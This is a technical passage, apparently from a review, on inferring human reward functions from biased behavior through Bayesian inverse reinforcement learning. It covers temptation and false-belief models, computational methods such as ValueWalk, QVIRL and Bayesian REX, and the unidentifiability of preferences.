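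In the second experiment, the judges saw no earlier outings, didn't know whether the person was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words. A typical explanation for Alice's path was that the person didn't know about the closer donut store or liked the second store better. Evans and colleagues translated the common explanations into statements about θ. For example, "Didn't know about D1" became assigning less than 15% probability to D1 being open. They then computed the marginal likelihood of the path under each statement. The three leading explanations for each path were the same in the judges' responses and in the calculation, and false beliefs and plain preferences ranked ahead of temptation in both.

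Temptation came out lower because the explanations were compared by marginal likelihood rather than by best fit. A naive planner can produce Alice's path only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. In the made-up example, if the observer's prior for the cafe's reward were uniform from 0 to 100, only 14% of it would lie between 16 and 30, so the marginal likelihood would be about 0.14 even though the best fit would be nearly perfect. Given evidence that Alice likes the cafe, as in the first experiment, rewards in that range become more probable and temptation becomes the leading explanation.

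In the third experiment, which used the three outings, 54% of 50 judges thought that the person preferred the cafe, close to the computed 0.59. This agreement is weak evidence, since coin tosses could also give 27 out of 50. The result still counts against the idea that people assume someone's most frequent choice is their favorite, because then nearly all the judges should have said donuts. But inferences that match human judgments can still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

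Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behavior of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information about R to identify the policy that would be best for them. This holds even when the observer has the right behavior model, so including hyperbolic discounting among the candidate models prevents some errors but doesn't determine a unique reward function. A joint posterior can still represent the remaining uncertainty by spreading probability over all the reward functions that fit the behavior.

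### Things the demonstrator did not notice

A person may also plan with a simplified picture of the world. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If the person doesn't realize the building is unlocked, they will go to the fast food restaurant, and an observer who assumes they know will conclude that they prefer fast food.

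The remedy is a joint posterior over the reward function R and the transition function T̃ that the person uses for planning, which may leave things out:

P(R, T̃ | data) ∝ P(data | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Rane and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes made of blocks, some of which had light-colored notches that a person could walk through. One of the simulated demonstrators preferred the pink goal to the yellow one but treated every block as solid. In the first of three mazes, it could reach the pink goal without using a notch and went there. In the other two, the pink goal could be reached only through notches, so the demonstrator went to the yellow one. Inferring rewards alone led to high confidence that the demonstrator preferred yellow, whereas the joint inference correctly identified its preference for pink.

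A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a demonstrator goes to the preferred goal with probability 0.9 when both goals seem reachable, and when only one seems reachable, goes to that one.

| Knows about notches? | Preferred goal | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Yes | Yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
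| No | Pink | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| No | Yellow | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes the demonstrator knows about notches gives pink a probability of 10%, while one who starts with equal weights on all four rows gives it 83%. If the demonstrator doesn't know about notches, the two trips to the yellow goal involved no choice, so only the first maze is evidence about preferences.

This case is better than the snack example because the behavior favors one model. Averaged over the two preferences, the three trips are about eleven times as probable under ignorance of the notches as under knowledge of them. In the snack example, the corresponding ratio between B and A is 1.02.

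Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to watch the simulated paths and say which goal the person preferred and whether that person knew about the notches. Their answers about preferences were much closer to the joint inference than to inference about rewards alone. Rane and colleagues also bound the difference in performance between a learner that accounts for the simplified picture and one that doesn't. The bound is proportional to the largest mismatch between T and T̃, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)². That factor is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99, so a small mismatch can greatly affect performance in tasks with long horizons.

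*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses a related model of limited attention but assumes the reward function is known and leaves the joint problem to future work. Its results suggest that the joint problem may be hard. In a simple driving task with 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers tried to recover each driver's tendency to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They estimated the tendencies for ice and cones well, but not the one for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the drivers attended to parked cars regardless of this tendency, so it had little effect on their behavior.

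### Inferring beliefs about how the world works

Rane and colleagues considered only two pictures of the world, one with notches and one without. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) allows the demonstrator to have almost any beliefs about what each action leads to. The method learns from recordings, without trying actions out. Most methods for this setting first estimate the transition function from the recordings, then hold it fixed while inferring rewards. Wei and colleagues infer the reward function and the demonstrator's beliefs together, since a person's choices also reveal what they expect to happen.

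Without further assumptions this can't work. Let P be one set of beliefs, P′ another, and V(s′) the value of being in state s′. Then replacing P with P′ and changing the reward function to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ Σ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

leaves the person's behavior exactly as it was. Suppose someone walks to a bakery, finding it open is worth 10 to them and finding it closed is worth 0, and γ = 0.9. They may think the bakery is open half the time and not mind the walk. Or they may think it is open 80% of the time and dislike the walk by 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7. No amount of watching them walk to the bakery will tell these apart.

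Rawat and Rust make the same point by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions, their formula gives 431 unknown numbers for the rewards, beliefs and discount factor together, while a policy contains only 30. Economists often respond by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead assume it and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game and inferred how players think the direction of a serve affects their chances.

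Wei and colleagues use a softer form of rational expectations. Their prior favors beliefs that would have predicted what happened in the recordings:

log P(beliefs) = λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a) + constant

P̂ is the transition function that the demonstrator believes in, and the sum runs over all recorded transitions. λ sets how accurate the observer assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are. At λ = 0 all beliefs are equally plausible, and as λ increases, the beliefs have to match the recorded transitions more closely.

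A large λ has a useful side effect, which is the main finding of the paper. When the beliefs are accurate on the recorded actions, maximizing the likelihood comes down to making the following difference as large as possible:

(total reward of the recorded behavior) − (total reward that the learner's policy expects under P̂)

Both totals are discounted, and the second includes a small bonus for randomness in the policy. The inference can increase the difference by adjusting R or P̂. The prior fixes P̂ for actions that appear in the recordings but leaves it free everywhere else, so the inference lowers the second total by adjusting P̂ so that unrecorded actions lead to bad states. The learner then plans with this pessimistic P̂ and gets a policy that does well even if the unfamiliar parts of the world are as bad as they could be.

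Suppose a taxi driver who knows the city well never takes a street that looks like a shortcut. There is probably something wrong with the street, and a learner should avoid it too. If the driver might be ill informed, avoiding the street is much weaker evidence of a problem. Here the learner's caution follows from the assumption that the demonstrator knows what they are doing, while other methods get similar caution by adding a penalty for unfamiliar situations, which someone has to design and tune.

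In a test on a five-by-five grid, the learner saw 100 walks by the demonstrator from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. With λ = 0.001, the inferred beliefs often included diagonal moves, usually toward the goal, which the grid doesn't allow. The learner thus attributed the demonstrator's choices partly to wishful thinking, and it also assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal. With λ = 0.5 or 10, the inferred beliefs included fewer impossible moves, and the high rewards were close to the goal.

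Wei and colleagues then ran two versions of their method on three simulated walking and running robots, with three sets of recordings for each and ten expert demonstrations. Their method beat the alternatives in six of the nine settings, came close to the best in two, and clearly lost in one, where the recordings covered little of what the expert did and the pessimism was probably excessive. The tests measured how well the robots moved and did not check whether the inferred rewards were right.

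The robustness also depends on the demonstrator being well informed, so the method is a poor fit for the people Evans and colleagues had in mind. If someone walks to a noodle shop without knowing it is closed, a large λ makes the true explanation less probable. A small λ makes it more plausible, but does the same for all the other combinations of beliefs and rewards that fit equally well. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to find priors that suit biased demonstrators.

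Their algorithm also looks for the single most probable combination of rewards and beliefs instead of averaging over combinations, although they note that standard approximations could supply the full posterior. In the snack example with an 80% prior on A, the most probable combination is A with d = +1. Someone who kept only that combination would conclude that the person prefers the snack and ignore the 21% chance that the person prefers the salad.

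## What the joint inference costs to compute

Keeping the whole joint posterior takes far more computing than keeping only its most probable combination. The snack example doesn't show this, because d goes straight into the formula for each choice. In a task with several steps, the noisily rational model requires Q*(s, a), the value of each action including everything that follows it. The observer has to compute those values by planning separately for every candidate reward function.

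The usual planning method, value iteration, takes the formula for someone who looks h steps ahead and increases h until the values settle. Each increase requires a pass through every state and action and carries news of a reward back by only one step, so a distant goal takes many passes to affect the values near the start. The cost of the whole inference is roughly

cost = number of models × reward functions tried per model × cost of one planning run

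### A count for five models

A grid of 10 by 10 squares with four actions has 400 pairs of state and action. If planning takes 100 passes over these pairs, a planning run makes 40,000 updates. An observer who tries 10,000 reward functions under each of five models needs 50,000 planning runs, or 2 billion updates, which a laptop can do within minutes.

But biased planners can take much more computation than unbiased ones. Suppose the five models are a noisily rational person, one who overlooks some passages, one who looks two steps ahead, and the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters from the previous section. The first two each take 40,000 updates per run, and the third takes only 800. For a hyperbolic discounter, the observer needs a separate table of values for each combination of steps left and delay. An outing of up to 100 steps has 5,050 such combinations, so each run takes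 about 2 million updates. Across all runs, the five models take 41 billion updates, 98% of them for the two hyperbolic discounters.

Unknown parameters add to the computation. Trying ten values of k, the steepness of discounting, multiplies the computation for the hyperbolic part by ten. Trying ten values of β adds almost no computation in the noisily rational model, because Q* doesn't depend on β, but it requires new planning runs in the model by Evans and colleagues, where people take their own future mistakes into account when they plan.

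### Trying every reward function, or a sample of them

The simplest approach is to list every combination of reward function and model, compute each likelihood, and add them up. This works for any planner the observer can simulate, including those that Evans and colleagues wrote as probabilistic programs. It is exact for the reward functions on the list, but the list grows quickly with the number of reward features. Five features with ten possible values each give 100,000 reward functions, and nine give a billion.

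Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples reward functions instead of listing them all. At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward function, plans for the new one, and scores both by prior times likelihood. If the new one scores higher, the algorithm always moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the current one. In the long run, it samples each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

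Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm, PolicyWalk, works this way. Successive samples resemble each other, so researchers measure speed by the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured 0.86 seconds for PolicyWalk on a grid with 9 states and 246 seconds, almost 290 times as long, on a grid with 16 times as many states (144).

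Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the posterior to propose larger changes that are still plausible. Adding it to PolicyWalk cut the time on the larger grid to 18 seconds. Both versions can handle biased planners, though these take longer to run, and the version with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also needs a planner whose output has a usable gradient.

Another option is to divide the work between processors. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) does this for noisily rational demonstrators with different reward functions, where the algorithm must also infer which demonstrators share a reward function. On a 10 by 10 grid, eight parallel workers were 4.8 times as fast as one, but the score for grouping the demonstrators correctly fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each worker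 adjusted its own copy of the reward functions, and the merging step then treated slightly different copies as different reward functions. An observer with five behavior models can avoid this by giving each model its own processor and combining the results once at the end.

### Working backward from values to rewards

Bajgar and colleagues found a way to avoid planning inside the loop. Once the values have settled, the planning formula holds with Q* on both sides, and rearranging it gives

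R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Computing rewards from values takes only one pass, unlike the reverse, which takes many. For example, if γ = 0.9 and an action worth 8.5 leads to a state worth 10, its immediate reward must be 8.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −0.5.

Their algorithm, ValueWalk, therefore proposes changes to the Q-values. It computes the likelihood from the proposed Q-values and the prior from the rewards they imply. It also applies a correction factor, because equal ranges of Q-values don't correspond to equal ranges of rewards. The gradient of the log posterior is also easy to compute, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On the 9-state grid, its samples did not differ significantly from PolicyWalk's.

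| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

The table gives the time per effective sample. If each of five models took as long per sample as the noisily rational one, drawing 1,000 effective samples for each on the largest grid would take 14 days with PolicyWalk, 26 hours with PolicyWalk plus Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and 64 minutes with ValueWalk.

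Whether the shortcut works for a biased planner depends on the bias. It can handle temptation like that in model B if the person doesn't foresee it, because the observer can add the pull of the snack when predicting a choice and leave it out when computing the reward. It should also work for someone with false beliefs about the environment, if the person's own transition function replaces the true one. A hyperbolic discounter is harder, because the values that guide their choices now differ from the values they use when imagining later choices, and the formula above no longer links the two. Bajgar and colleagues tested only the noisily rational model.

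ValueWalk is still slow on tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, where it took 2 to 19 hours. An older method, AVRIL, took 1 to 5 minutes, but it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values and so understates the uncertainty about rewards.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes QVIRL, the newest method in this line, which comes close to combining AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's accuracy. QVIRL uses variational inference. It assumes that the posterior over Q-values is multivariate normal, then adjusts the means, variances and correlations to explain the demonstrations while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution that has approximately the same mean and variance.

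Training QVIRL takes 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. On 100 random grids, the true reward fell within each method's 90% range in 90% of states for QVIRL, 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw images, which took 90 minutes for the Atari game Pong and about 7 hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor. It is less reliable about unlikely but bad outcomes, which matter most to a cautious planner. When Bajgar and colleagues used each method's posterior to plan for the worst 10% of cases, QVIRL's policies scored 50 in those cases and ValueWalk's 62, where 100 is the score of the best policy under the true reward function. QVIRL assumes a noisily rational demonstrator with a known β, and Bajgar and colleagues leave inferring β for later work.

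### Training one network for a whole family of people

An observer can also do the planning computation in advance. This approach, called amortized inference, trains a neural network to imitate any of a range of people, given parameters θ that describe the person. After training, the observer can predict how a person with a new θ would act by running the network once.

In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), Kwon, Schrater and colleagues built such a network for agents with false beliefs. Here θ covers an agent's rewards, its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, and the noise in its senses. The network trains with a new θ in every episode until it can act well across the whole range of θ. The observer then adjusts θ step by step to make the recorded behavior more likely.

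In the test task, which came from neuroscience, a "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground and the agent has to steer to that spot by estimating its own movement. The method closely recovered a simulated agent's parameters from 500 trials. But it returns only the best-fitting θ, so an observer who wants a posterior would have to add a sampling step.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) compute a posterior in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*. They model people who aim at a target, for example by throwing a bean bag. Each throw depends on what the person sees, what distances they expect, how precisely they move, and how much they mind effort or missing. Training the neural network took 10 minutes. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a person with 60 trials then took 10 seconds, so analyzing 100 such people would take under half an hour, including training. In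 a case with a known exact solution, the network recovered the parameters as accurately as the exact calculation did.

Both methods allow for biased people, but only for biases that the training covers. Someone with false beliefs still chooses the best action according to those beliefs, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network. A naive hyperbolic discounter makes plans and then abandons them, which a network trained to maximize a fixed total of rewards wouldn't reproduce. Straub and colleagues' method also covers only single actions, so it doesn't need the long planning runs that make IRL computationally demanding. With either method, any error in the network becomes an error in the likelihood.

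### Replacing demonstrations with rankings

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning altogether by using a different kind of data. Someone ranks pairs of demonstrations, and the likelihood that they prefer demonstration j to demonstration i is

P(j preferred to i) = exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)))

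R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards along demonstrations i and j. The researchers first train a neural network to summarize each game screen as a short list of features, then freeze it. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the algorithm can add up each demonstration's features once and reuse the totals for every set of weights it tries.

Bayesian REX drew 100,000 posterior samples for Atari games in 5 minutes on a laptop. Finding the Q-values for one reward function in such a game can take hours or days. Even at one hour each, doing this for 100,000 reward functions would take more than 11 years.

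The likelihood contains no planner, so it doesn't depend on the demonstrators' planning biases. The person ranking the demonstrations may also be biased, but an observer can often model this with little extra computation. For example, if the person overrates demonstrations that end well, the observer can add a term for the ending to R(i) and R(j). The method needs rankings, so it can't be used with only a record of what someone did. It also can't recover a reward that depends on something missing from the frozen features.

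### Why the weights of the models are harder to compute

Most of these methods produce a posterior over rewards within one behavior model. Averaging over models also requires each model's marginal likelihood, P(data | M), and an MCMC sampler never computes it. The sampler compares two reward functions through the ratio

P(R′ | data, M) / P(R | data, M) = [P(data | R′, M) × P(R′ | M)] / [P(data | R, M) × P(R | M)]

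P(data | M) cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the left-hand side. We can therefore sample perfectly from the posteriors under models A and B and still not know how much weight to give either model.

Computing that weight means averaging the likelihood over the whole prior. *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) points out that this is an integral with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. A 10 by 10 grid with a separate reward for each square requires a 100-dimensional integral. *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) describes this step as the main computational effort in Bayesian model selection.

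*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) reviews the estimators. The most direct one draws reward functions from the prior and averages their likelihoods. It is right on average but wastes most of its draws when few reward functions fit the data. If only one in 10,000 fits, 1,000 draws have a 90% chance of missing all of them.

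The harmonic mean estimator reuses samples from the posterior, averaging 1/likelihood and then inverting the result. In the snack example, 98.2% of posterior samples under model A have d = +1, but the other 1.8% have such a low likelihood that they contribute half of the average. A set of 50 samples has a 40% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate is then 0.00217, about twice the correct 0.00111. With equal priors and a correct value for model B, this error raises the weight on A from 50% to 66% and the averaged probability that the person prefers the snack from 50% to 67%.

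Better estimators exist. Importance sampling draws reward functions from a distribution close to the posterior and weights each one to correct for not sampling from the prior. Laplace's method fits a normal curve around the most probable reward function and computes the integral from the curve's height and width. It needs few planning runs, but it works poorly when very different reward functions explain the behavior equally well, as often happens in IRL. Nested sampling reduces the integral to one dimension but still needs many likelihood evaluations, each of which requires a planning run.

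An observer could also let the sampler move between models and count how often it visits each one. Llorente and colleagues warn that such samplers are hard to tune and can get stuck. In the snack example, the two good explanations are A with d = +1 and B with d = −1. To get from one to the other, a sampler that can't change the model and d at the same time has to pass through an explanation that is at least 29 times less probable.

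Straub and colleagues instead compare models by how well they predict data points left out of the fit, which they can estimate from posterior samples. This helps researchers choose between models, but it doesn't give the probabilities needed for Bayesian model averaging. When listing every reward function is computationally feasible, doing so gives the marginal likelihood directly.

| Method | Cost | Use with biased planners | Main limits |
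| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing every reward function | One planning run per reward function and model | Any planner that the observer can simulate | The list grows exponentially with the number of features |
| PolicyWalk | 246 s per effective sample with 144 states | Any planner with a computable likelihood | Slow, and gives no marginal likelihood |
| ValueWalk | 0.77 s per effective sample with 144 states; 2–19 hours on continuous tasks | Possible for some biases, but untested | Gives no marginal likelihood |
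| QVIRL | 2–15 minutes; up to 7 hours for Atari games | Untested; β is fixed | Less accurate about the worst cases |
| Inverse rational control | One training run for the whole family, then a search for each agent | False beliefs and noisy senses | Gives only the best-fitting parameters |
| Straub and colleagues' network | 10 minutes of training, then 10 s for 20,000 samples | Biased expectations and personal costs | Covers only single actions |
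| Bayesian REX | 5 minutes for 100,000 samples | Needs no planner | Needs rankings and adequate features |

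## When the data cannot tell the candidate models apart

In the snack example, "A with d = +1" and "B with d = −1" both put the chance of a snack at 73.1%, so observing more meals never changes the ratio of their probabilities. If the person keeps eating snacks at this rate, the data eventually rule out the other two explanations, and the probability that the person prefers the snack settles at the prior probability of A.

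Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when even unlimited data can't determine it. Here the person's preference is unidentifiable, even though the list has only two models and one of them may be exactly right.

### Every reward function fits every behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who allows every possible behavior model can't avoid ties between candidate models. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a behavior model p with p(R) = π, such as the model that ignores the reward function and always returns π. So an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation still couldn't rule out any reward function. To use Bayes' theorem, the observer must supply a prior over behavior models, and the answer depends on that prior.

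It is also hard to act safely without knowing the reward function. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would under the same reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest possible. In the snack example, suppose each food is worth between −1 and 1 per meal, and someone stocks the kitchen so that a share q of the meals are snacks. The regret per meal can be as high as 2q if the person prefers salad and 2(1 − q) if they prefer snacks. The worst case is smallest at q = ½, where it is 1, half of the maximum of 2.

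### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. An observer could do the same by giving more prior probability to simpler pairs of reward function and behavior model. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair.

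Suppose a person always eats salad at noon and a snack in the evening. Here are five pairs that predict exactly this:

| Behavior model | Reward function |
| --- | --- |
| Fully rational: takes the food with the highest reward | 1 for salad at noon and for a snack in the evening, 0 otherwise |
| Fully anti-rational: takes the food with the lowest reward | −1 for salad at noon and for a snack in the evening, 0 otherwise |
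| Indifferent: follows this schedule whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Tempted: takes the better food at noon, and the snack in the evening regardless | Salad is always better |
| Reversed: takes the worse food at noon, and the snack in the evening regardless | Snacks are always better |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs degenerate. Each pair just copies the person's schedule into the reward function or the behavior model.

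A simplicity prior favors degenerate pairs because copying the behavior takes little extra code. Any pair that fits the behavior can also generate it, by applying the behavior model to the reward function, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. A degenerate pair needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is always close to the shortest pair that fits.

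A realistic account of human behavior probably needs a longer program than a degenerate one. For example, people's bids for goods can shift with the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of the effect for each product. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this and sometimes change their minds. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, an account that is 20 bits longer than a degenerate one has a prior probability about a million times lower.

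Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this gap in complexity but don't prove it. They do prove that every pair has a reversed version of nearly the same complexity, as in the last two rows of the table, because flipping the sign of the reward function and flipping it back inside the behavior model takes only a few characters of code. So even if a simplicity prior favored the tempted person who likes salad, it would give almost as much weight to the reversed person who likes snacks.

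Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent pair still scores just as well. Requiring the reward function and the behavior model to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs, but an observer could get around this by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest. The results do depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short, but they would need to know the answer first.

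### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the observer knows the person's entire policy, so its conclusion isn't due to a shortage of data. This makes it different from the more familiar ambiguity in IRL, where several reward functions fit one behavior model. Watching someone in several environments can reduce that ambiguity, and Rawat and Rust cite a proof that the inferred rewards carry over to new environments if the observed ones differ enough. More environments don't help when the behavior model is unrestricted, because the degenerate pairs fit the person's behavior in all of them.

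When the list of models is short, the data can still fit only one of them, which is consistent with the theorem. In the snack example, a person who ate snacks at 95% of meals would fit only model B with d = +1, and one who ate them at 27% of meals would fit only model A with d = −1.

The data also covers only what people do, not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose cards almost certainly beat Bob's, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate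 it from Bob's manner and match the bet if it was below 50%. To use the same method on a human brain, an observer would have to know what its activity represents.

### Restricting the list

Excluding models of anti-rational and indifferent people from the candidates removes most of the absurd explanations, but models A and B are both reasonable and still fit the data equally well.

A restricted list can also hide a tie. Suppose the pull of temptation in model B were 1.5 instead of 2. A tempted person with d = −1 would then eat snacks 62.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for an untempted person with d = +1. If the person were in fact untempted, about 114 meals would favor that explanation by 20 to 1 on average. But the meals can separate the two explanations only because d must be exactly +1 or −1. If d can be any number, a tempted person with d = −0.5 also eats snacks 73.1% of the time,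 and the tie returns. An observer who gets a clear answer from a short list should check whether small changes to the numbers on the list would change that answer.

A more principled restriction is to assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, which researchers call resource rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests building this assumption into the prior and argues that it may avoid the problem that defeats a simplicity prior. The assumption does count against the hypothesis that people are anti-rational, since such people would be working hard to get what they don't want. But Armstrong and Mindermann expect the approach to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that explaining biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved would treat what evolution selected for as what people want.

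Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. No observation of behavior can establish these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share such assumptions.

Economists rely on them as well, often without saying so. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show that choices alone can't reveal well-being even if people are perfectly rational. Someone who always keeps candy in the house may enjoy having the option, or may be happier without it but find it too painful to admit that they can't resist. Their choices would be the same in either case. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) criticizes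 research on public policy for failing to address this problem, even though that research's recommendations depend on how common each preference and each kind of mistake is.

### Looking where the bias is absent

An observer can make progress by finding a situation where one of the two unknowns is already clear. Kőszegi and Rabin start from situations where the preference is obvious. Suppose that after three heads in a row, someone turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Everyone prefers more money, so this person presumably thinks that tails is due. If they care only about the average payout, they must put the chance of heads below 46%. An observer who knows about this mistake can interpret less obvious choices. If, after three heads, the same person would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails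 than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, they probably like oranges more.

A situation without the bias is easier to find when the bias is temptation. Suppose the person in the snack example also chooses some meals a day ahead, and that a snack has no extra pull that far in advance. Those advance choices then follow the formula for model A, even if the person is tempted at the meal itself.

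Each advance choice of salad therefore multiplies the odds for "tempted, prefers salad" over "not tempted, prefers the snack" by e, or about 2.7, and each advance choice of a snack divides them by e. After the original ten meals, three advance choices of salad raise the probability that the person prefers salad from 49.6% to 95% with equal priors on the models, and from 21% to 84% with an 80% prior on A. If the person does prefer salad, moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes six or seven advance choices on average, whereas no number of ordinary meals would be enough.

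Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, ran almost this experiment with 200 employees in Amsterdam. The employees chose a free snack for the following week, fruit or something less healthy like a chocolate bar. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again. Among those who had chosen fruit, between 62% and 82% switched to an unhealthy snack, depending on how hungry they were at each choice. At most 8% of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. If everyone in a group had the same preference, these shifts would correspond to a pull of 1.2 to 1.9 in model B's formula, so the 2 in the example is slightly above this range.

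The same experiment suggests that advance choices may not be free of temptation. Among people who were going to receive their snack when hungry, 78% of those who were also hungry when they chose in advance picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just had lunch. An observer who uses advance choices should therefore collect them after lunch.

Temptation doesn't show up in every setting, either. Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, analyzed 3,666 choices at a college canteen and found no inconsistency between advance and immediate choices at the level of whole meals. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, found a lot of it in two grocery delivery programs. About half of their customers agreed to be bound by their advance choices, but the most inconsistent customers were less likely to agree. An observer therefore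 can't identify the people most prone to temptation just by asking who wants to be bound.

### Which choice shows what the person wants

Treating the advance choice as the true preference is a normative assumption. People may instead choose honestly at the meal and try to look virtuous when choosing in advance, since they give up nothing by doing so then. Suppose the wish to look healthy lowers a snack's appeal by 2 in advance choices and has no effect at the meal.

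| Explanation | d | P(snack) on the spot | P(snack) in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not tempted | +1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Tempted on the spot | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Virtuous in advance | +1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Advance choices can rule out the explanation in the top row. The other two explanations fit any mixture of advance and immediate choices equally well, but they imply different things about what the person wants.

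Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference?* illustrates this problem with Norah, who chooses an apple a week ahead and a Snickers bar when the time comes. If only choices that stay the same in every context count, Norah's choices don't show which is better for her. If only choices made after careful thought count, the apple is probably better. Ferreira prefers to ask Norah afterwards which choice she would want herself to repeat, and she might well say the Snickers. In a survey of 929 people that Ferreira cites, what people said they would choose differed from what they would want to choose 28% of the time.

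A hyperbolic discounter may not have a single preference to infer, because their preferences can change as a reward gets closer. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone joins a gym because exercising looks worthwhile in advance, but goes home when the time comes. The rewards are the same at both times, and the discounting formula doesn't determine which evaluation a helpful machine should follow.

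An observer who wants to assume less can rely only on choices that agree in both settings. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, this gives a clear answer for roughly 60% of the employees and none for the rest. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, find the same trade-off more generally, with some plausible restrictions identifying preferences only partly and others completely.

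### Choosing questions that separate the models

Once the observer has decided what to assume, they can look for the most useful question to ask. A common measure is mutual information, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which explanation is true:

I(q) = Σ P(M) P(y | M, q) log₂ [P(M | y, q) / P(M)]

Here q is the question, y is an answer, M is one of the competing explanations, and the sum runs over all pairs of M and y. The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely explanations.

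Observing another ordinary meal gives 0 bits of information for distinguishing "A with d = +1" from "B with d = −1". Paying the person to eat salad doesn't help, because a payment worth x lowers the chance of a snack to σ(1 − x) under both explanations. Having the person choose in advance gives 0.16 bits, because it removes the temptation without changing how good the food is. But an advance choice gives 0 bits for distinguishing temptation on the spot from virtue in advance.

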